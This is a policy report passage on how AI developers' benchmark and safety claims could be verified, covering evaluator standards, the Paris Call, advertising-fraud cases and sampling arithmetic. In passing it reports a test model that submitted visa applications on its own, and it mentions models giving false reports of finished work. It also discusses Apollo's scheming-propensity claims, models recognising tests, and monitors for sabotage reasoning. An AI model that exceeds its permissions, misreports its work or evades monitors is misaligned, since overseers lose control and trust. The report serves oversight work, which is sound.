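The government task force overseeing the accord has been firmer about incidents, telling companies in October to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the directive followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reports could help evaluators judge whether a model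 behaves as well as its developer claims, if the government shares them.

### Evaluators' standards and the Paris Call

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, published its own standard, AEF-1, in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Like the EU code, it mentions 20 business days, which is "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, according to the text miclchen quotes.

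AEF-1 covers how evaluators work, so they could apply it to a benchmark claim as easily as to a safety test. But it has no legal force, so if an evaluator turns down a three-day test that falls short of the standard, the developer can hire someone less demanding. The standard would have more effect if the White House accord or the Illinois law required auditors to meet it.

Two other documents, one from governments and one from developers, give guidance on outside evaluation but do not require developers to allow it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain, the EU and the United States, said in a July best-practice document that third-party evaluators are crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate"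 to confirm claims about critical safety capabilities.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, covers capabilities more broadly. In the full text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks". They also promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a developer that already does very little could argue that it is keeping this promise.

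The promise to disclose capabilities has no such qualification and is not limited to dangerous ones, so it could apply to a mathematics score. However, the declaration does not specify how much a developer must disclose about its settings, and a developer can disclose a score without anyone else repeating the test. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, which could be more useful if it made scores from different companies easier to compare.

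Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six states and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc also reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking enforcement. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

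### Misleading customers and investors

General laws against deceptive advertising apply to AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. Securities law bans materially misleading statements to investors, including investors in private companies.

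Regulators have used these laws against several companies for claims about how well their AI worked:

| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies (2024) | Its hospital software had a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Settlement with the Texas attorney general, no fine |
| Presto Automation (2025) | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, no fine |
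| Nate (2025) | Its shopping app completed over 90% of purchases automatically | The real rate was effectively zero | Civil and criminal fraud charges against the founder |
| Workado (2025) | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent testing found 53% on general text | FTC order to stop making unsupported claims, no fine |

The Workado case is the closest to a dispute over a benchmark. The FTC said the company had built its model to classify academic writing but advertised it for text in general, where it did little better than chance. A developer could face a similar argument if it presented its score on tidy programming tasks as the success rate customers should expect on their own code.

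The settlement with Pieces, which denied wrongdoing, comes closest to a rule for capability claims. If the company advertises a performance measure, it must either explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. Pieces had claimed a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. Supporting that with 95% confidence would require checking about 300,000 outputs and finding no severe hallucinations. The settlement applies only to Pieces, but it shows that a regulator can write such a requirement in ordinary language.

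None of the four cases involved a leading developer, and OpenAI's 25% score for o3 shows why such a case would be difficult. The result was true, though it came from a setting that nobody could buy, and is easier to defend than an invented number. OpenAI had also mentioned the "aggressive test-time compute settings", had published a lower score and was not yet selling o3. A regulator would have to show that reasonable customers expected the released model to achieve the higher score and cared about it.

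A vague boast carries even less legal risk, because courts generally treat a phrase like "our smartest model yet" as puffery, meaning praise that no sensible buyer takes as fact. Regulators can test a precise score, so these laws slightly discourage developers from making claims that outsiders can check.

The penalties are often mild. The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. Instead, the FTC gets an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. By the time a case ends, the developer may well have replaced the model. British law is tougher. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

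Investor lawsuits may be a bigger deterrent. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research was in such a document. The same statement in a system card would usually be harder to sue over, because investors would have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

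These laws can also give a voluntary pledge some legal force. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, the FTC could treat that as deception even though the White House accord is not law.

The table sets out the position in December 2026 for different kinds of claim.

| Claim | Binding law | Voluntary commitments | What no rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
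| A false benchmark score | Consumer and securities law | Paris Call promise to disclose capabilities | An outside re-run |
| A true score from settings customers can't buy | Consumer and securities law, if the announcement is misleading | Paris Call promise to disclose limitations | Publication of the full settings, cost and failed attempts |
| A vague boast, such as "our smartest model yet" | Usually none | None | Any evidence |
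| The model is below a danger threshold | EU AI Act and SB 53, with New York and Illinois from January 2027 | External evaluation under the EU code and Paris Call | An outside test before release in the United States |
| The model behaves well | The same safety laws if bad behaviour could be catastrophic, otherwise consumer and securities law | EU code, and the White House accord's audit of controls | An outside test for everyday faults, such as false reports of finished work |
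| The overall risk is low | The same safety laws, plus compliance audits in Illinois from 2028 | EU code and White House accord | An outsider's agreement with the conclusion |

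## How a verification rule for capability announcements could be set

No law requires a developer to let outsiders re-run a benchmark before it advertises the score. Computer manufacturers have worked for years under something closer to such a rule when they publish results from MLPerf, a family of tests that measure how fast a computer system trains or runs AI models. An industry consortium called MLCommons owns the MLPerf name, and its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company to put the word "unverified" next to a score wherever it publishes one it has not submitted for review.

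MLCommons enforces its rule through its trademark, so it didn't need legislation. The owner of an AI benchmark could do the same, and a regulator could apply a similar rule to all benchmarks. Either would have to decide which announcements the rule covers, what the developer must disclose, who checks the claim and how soon, and what happens when the advertised number is wrong.

### Which claims should trigger a check

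A system card can contain hundreds of results, and outsiders can't repeat them all. A workable rule would require a re-run of any score the developer uses to sell the model, either in a launch announcement or to support a claim that it beat a competitor. Other scores would need the same disclosure but wouldn't be re-run automatically.

The rule could also cover safety comparisons. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. A developer that uses the phrase could name the evaluations behind it and give both models' scores.

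If the rule applies only to numerical claims, a developer can avoid it by calling its model "our smartest yet" and publishing no numbers. Customers would then know less than they do now, so complying has to be easy for developers that report their numbers honestly.

Silence about dangerous capabilities would be worse, so releasing a model should trigger that duty, whatever the developer claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a similar trigger for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Their standard would cover any paper that reports testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, whatever the test found and even if the authors left out the conclusion. Ordinary benchmark scores would be exempt unless the authors used them to argue that a model was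 safe enough.

People who announce that a model *can't* do something should also have to describe their test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that academics who can't afford the newest models may end up testing older ones. It offers a checklist, VERSIO-AI, of what authors should disclose so that readers can reconstruct the tested configuration.

### Before or after the announcement

The table compares four designs.

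| Design | Accuracy | Delay | Cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Depends on the developer's honesty, though experts can spot flattering settings | None | Some staff time | Leave out the settings that gave worse scores |
| "Unverified" label until an outside check | The same number, with a warning | None | Low until someone does the check | Never ask for a check |
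| Verification before the announcement | Best from the first day | Days or weeks | An outside run for every score | Replace the score with a boast, or look for a lenient evaluator |
| Verification afterwards, with a deadline and a duty to correct | Poor at first if the claim is wrong, good after the deadline | None | An outside run for every score, or for a random sample | Announce loudly and correct quietly |

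Disclosure requires the fewest resources, and the other designs can't work without it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls transparency "a weak governance instrument" but a necessary precondition for stronger ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that a developer's own account doesn't verify its claims and that an outside party should do the scoring.

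Readers would soon ignore a warning label that appeared on every score. MLCommons gives companies a reason to seek review by letting those that submit their results publish on the official publication date, while others must wait another two weeks. A company that compares an unverified score with a verified one must also note that the unverified result may come from inconsistent methods.

The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, which cover MLCommons' AI safety benchmark, are stricter and prohibit companies from publishing any results except official ones. Under such a ban, a developer could still start selling a model and add the score later. But customers would have to choose without the score in the first weeks, and the developer would press the evaluator to finish quickly.

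The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that tested o3 before its release, publishes its results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the public release, and sponsors can't extend this deadline. A rule for capability announcements should count its deadline from the announcement instead. OpenAI advertised o3's 25% score about four months before it released the model, so a check due 30 days after release could have left the score unexamined until May 2025. The rule should also require the developer to give the evaluator the configuration it advertised, even if that configuration is not for sale.

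For ordinary capability scores, the best rule would probably require full disclosure and an "unverified" label on the first day, an outside re-run within 30 days, and a correction if the scores were wrong. This wouldn't delay the launch. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs to be checked before release, because correcting the claim later can't undo an attack.

### A disclosure for an imaginary score

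Suppose an imaginary developer, Alder, announces on 10 December that its model Tern 2 scored 20% on an imaginary benchmark called HardMath. The benchmark has 250 private problems and 50 public ones. Alder's disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Result | 50 of 250 problems solved (20%), with a 95% interval of 15% to 25% |
| Checkpoint | Saved on 20 November. The version on sale has the same weights, plus a safety filter that was off during the test |
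| Scaffold | Alder's own, version 1.4, with Python and no internet access. The code is public |
| Test-time compute | Up to 1,000,000 tokens per attempt, at an average cost of $12 at list prices |
| Attempts | Eight per problem, with the most common answer submitted. With one attempt, the score was 13% |
| Settings tried | Three scaffolds. Alder chose between them on the public problems only |
| Problem subset | All 250 private problems, benchmark version 2.1 |
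| Leakage controls | Alder received the questions on 22 November, after it had saved the checkpoint, and has never had the answers |
| Evaluator | Alder ran the model, and the benchmark's owner marked the answers. An outside evaluator will repeat the test by 9 January |

An honest headline would then be "20% with eight attempts per problem, 13% with one (unverified)". A customer who asks each question once should expect something closer to 13%. The advertised method costs $96 a problem, or $24,000 for the whole run.

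Readers can tell from the line about settings that Alder didn't pick the best of three scores on the private problems.

Nothing in the table reveals a test question. *The Benchmark Ceiling* similarly proposes that companies using benchmarks to show compliance with regulations should have to disclose how difficult the questions are, whether anyone has checked for leakage into training data, who wrote the hardest questions and when the benchmark was last updated. They could keep the live questions secret.

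OpenAI also wants evaluation reports to describe the scaffold. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes STREAM, a template by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, which helps outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail to assess the test.

### How many problems the check needs

To estimate a score p to within a margin of error E, an evaluator needs about

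n = z² × p(1 − p) / E²

problems, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a score near 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that gives

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 245.9

so the evaluator needs 246 problems. HardMath has just enough. An evaluator who had no idea what score to expect should assume 50%, the worst case, and would need 385. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many problems, or 984 for a score near 20%.

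Many well-known tests are smaller. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation tests commercial models on its second benchmark with a hidden set of 120 tasks. A score of 20% on that set has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. On the 43 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, the same score would have a margin of 12 points.

As with METR's tasks, running each problem several times helps less than adding new ones. Suppose a quarter of the variation in Tern 2's results came from chance differences between runs, and the rest from which problems were chosen. Running each problem four times would reduce the number of problems needed from 246 to 200 but increase the number of runs from 246 to 800, so repeated runs make sense mainly when problems are scarce.

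If the evaluator only wants to check Alder's score on these 250 problems, it can save money by testing a random 125 of them. At $96 a problem, this would cost $12,000. It would estimate the score on the full set to within 5 points, ignoring variation between runs, but would not show whether Tern 2 does as well on new problems.

### When the two scores disagree

Suppose the evaluator instead tests Tern 2 on 250 new problems of the same difficulty. If nothing is wrong with Alder's claim, chance will produce a gap of more than 7 points about one time in 20. A result of 14% would therefore not prove the claim false, while 12% would be good evidence against it.

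A developer could exploit that tolerance by exaggerating every score by 5 points. The simplest remedy is to always print the evaluator's score beside the developer's, and to require a correction only when the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The tolerance should depend on the number of problems. When ARC Prize verifies community submissions on its second benchmark, it accepts a hidden-set score within 3 points of the public-set score. If both sets were random samples of 120 tasks, an honest submission with a true score of 20% would fall outside that range more than half the time. ARC Prize has closely matched the difficulty of the two sets, which makes such misses less likely, but which puzzles a system can solve still depends partly on luck.

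MLCommons gives a company three business days to take down material that breaks its rules. It can ask for corrections to blog posts and papers, or tell a company that made a false claim at a conference to issue a public statement. It can also refuse the company's future submissions, and it may permanently mark the results of repeat offenders as non-compliant. An AI developer should likewise have to publish a corrected score wherever it advertised the original, including in its next livestream if it first made the claim in one.

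Developers must also keep the tested checkpoint available until the check is over. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a correction by retiring the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication depends on access to the same model after newer versions have replaced it.

Evaluators also make mistakes, such as the faulty answers in FrontierMath, so developers need a way to appeal. MLCommons can settle disputes by a vote of the benchmark's working group. ARC Prize's board takes advice from a panel of outside academics, which seems a better model for disputes between rival developers.

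### Proofs, contests and hidden tests

Re-running a test is only one kind of check. A computer may be able to verify a mathematical answer with near certainty, but this confirms less of the announcement than it seems to.

Anthropic's formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it announced with Claude Fable 5.2, is a good example of a result that others can verify without trusting the developer. A formalisation is a version of a proof that a computer can check line by line. If the checker accepts it, and people confirm that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem, the proof is correct.

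But Fermat's Last Theorem had already been proved, so the news was that the model could formalise the proof in 30 hours. The checker can't confirm the time, the number of agents, the cost or how much people helped. Evidence for those would have to come from complete, dated logs, including every message from a person. A later re-run would be a poor substitute, because newer models may have trained on the published proof.

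An evaluator can avoid the problem by setting the conditions beforehand. Epoch AI did this in its test on open Erdős problems, so readers know that GPT-6 Astra had 66 failures as well as two proofs. A developer could get much of the same benefit by giving an outsider its list of target problems, its budget and its rules for human help before starting.

Contest grading has similar limits. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded OpenAI's. The choice of grader mattered because the official marking scheme was not public, and losing one mark would have lowered the result to silver.

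Even official graders could judge only the proofs they were given. The olympiad's president said the organisers could not validate how much computing the companies had used or whether people had been involved. A contest is also a small sample. Each model solved five of the six problems, which is consistent with a true success rate on similar problems from about 44% to 97%.

A score on a hidden test set run by a third party is better evidence of general ability than a score on public questions. ARC Prize's early puzzles ask a model to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares scores on public and hidden puzzles. A program that had won an earlier competition scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the hidden ones, so an announcement based on the public puzzles would have more than doubled its score.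 Claude 3.5 fell from 21% to 14%, while Ryan Greenblatt's entry scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the hidden ones.

Hidden questions don't stay hidden forever. ARC Prize calls the set it uses to test commercial models "semi-private" because it has to send the puzzles to the developers' servers. It requires developers to agree not to retain the puzzles and plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also keeps a fully private set for its own competition.

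ARC Prize publishes the outputs, cost and individual scores for its earlier benchmarks. It accepts donations and computing credits from AI developers but discloses them, and it gives sponsors no access to the hidden puzzles. Staff and board members with an interest in a developer take no part in decisions about testing its models. A verification rule could adopt nearly all these terms unchanged.

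### Claims about safety

There is no answer key for the claim that a model won't work against its developer. The claim-based approach of Apollo Research still gives embedded evaluators something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make in order to continue safely:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
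2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo is testing close versions of these claims at OpenAI. Writing the claims down in advance makes it harder for either side to redefine success afterwards and helps readers see what would disprove each one. To test the claim about monitors, evaluators could train a model to plan sabotage and check whether the monitors detect it. A single miss would disprove a claim of perfect detection, but even many successes would leave some doubt about subtler plans.

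The claim about strong evaluations is weaker than it looks because models can recognise that they are being tested. A rule could require a developer who announces that outsiders found no tendency towards subversion to state in the same announcement how often the model showed signs of recognising the tests.

Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI therefore keeps considerable control over what Apollo publishes, but readers can see where OpenAI has used that control.

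The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed this open letter in September. They want a time limit on redaction, and they want evaluators to have full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They also want several evaluation organisations inside each developer, with the right to report where their conclusions differ. The time limit is particularly important for a rule with deadlines, because without it a developer could delay a bad result by negotiating over its wording.

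Brookings warns that access is not evidence, and this applies to all of these arrangements. An announcement that "independent evaluators worked inside our company" should count as unverified until one of those evaluators reports on a stated claim.

### Too few evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so a rule that required METR or Apollo to check every claim would fail within weeks.

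Benchmark re-runs need much less expert labour than reviews of a company's evidence, so an organisation that knows little about scheming could do them. Evaluators could also check a random sample of scores. If a developer advertises 40 scores and has inflated four, an evaluator who checks five at random has a 43% chance of catching at least one. Checking ten raises the chance to 70%. The developer must publish its settings before the sample is drawn, and if any score fails, the evaluator should check all the rest.

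*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) recommends something similar for models trained with public money in India. Developers would report scores on a specified set of benchmarks along with their test conditions, and outsiders would evaluate at least some of them.

Evaluators could also match the depth of a safety check to the size of the change. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for a minor update, deeper access for a significant jump in capability, and access to the model's internals for a step change. A developer would have an incentive to call every update minor, so someone else should classify each update, perhaps using scores from outside evaluations.

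None of this solves the shortage of people who can do the most in-depth evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators work inside developers continuously, with the same access as staff who do comparable risk assessments, but acknowledges that this will require more evaluators. Until there are enough, a rule should reserve those who can do this work for checking claims that a model is safe enough to release.

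### Secrets

Alder might object that its scaffold is a trade secret. In that case, it could let the evaluator run the scaffold in confidence and publish only a description. If it refused, it could still advertise a score from a standard public scaffold.

Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the same idea to safety claims. In their system, authors normally publish everything needed to repeat the test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and readers get a summary that explains the redactions. If even a panel can't see the material, the claim can still appear as background but can't support a conclusion such as "below the threshold".

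This is better than forcing publication or accepting the developer's word. They give a live test of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as an example of evidence that nobody outside could review. A government evaluator with security clearance could probably review most such tests, so this category should be small. Reviewers would check the choice of category to stop authors from picking whichever suits them. The panel could also order the release of material that isn't really sensitive.

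### Small developers and open weights

A $24,000 test is trivial for OpenAI but could be a serious expense for a small company. ARC Prize limits its spending to $10,000 per run. At Tern 2's advertised settings, that would pay for only 104 HardMath problems and raise the margin of error to nearly 8 points. If a developer wants credit for an expensive setting, it should pay the extra cost of checking it, preferably through a common fund so that it doesn't choose its own evaluator.

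Small developers can also have trouble getting their claims checked. ARC Prize's verified leaderboard accepts commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month, and MLCommons reviews results only from members and approved test partners. Under a labelling rule, a start-up with an excellent model could stay "unverified" indefinitely while its larger competitors were verified.

The rule could exempt companies below a revenue threshold from paying for a check but still require the disclosure, which takes little more than honest record-keeping. The common fund could pay to check a few of these companies' most surprising claims. ARC Prize already does this on a small scale. It selects some exceptional open-source entries for verification and reimburses up to $2,500 for each new high score it reproduces.

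Open-weight models are easier to check because an evaluator can run them on its own machines, so the hidden questions never reach the developer. The disclosure should identify the exact weight files, since other companies may host altered or faulty versions under the same name. A company that modifies an open model and advertises a new score should have to make its own disclosure.

The rule's deadline is less suitable for open-weight models with dangerous capabilities, because the developer can't recall the weights after publishing them. Outsiders would therefore have to check those models before release, even if the developer makes no claim about what they can do.
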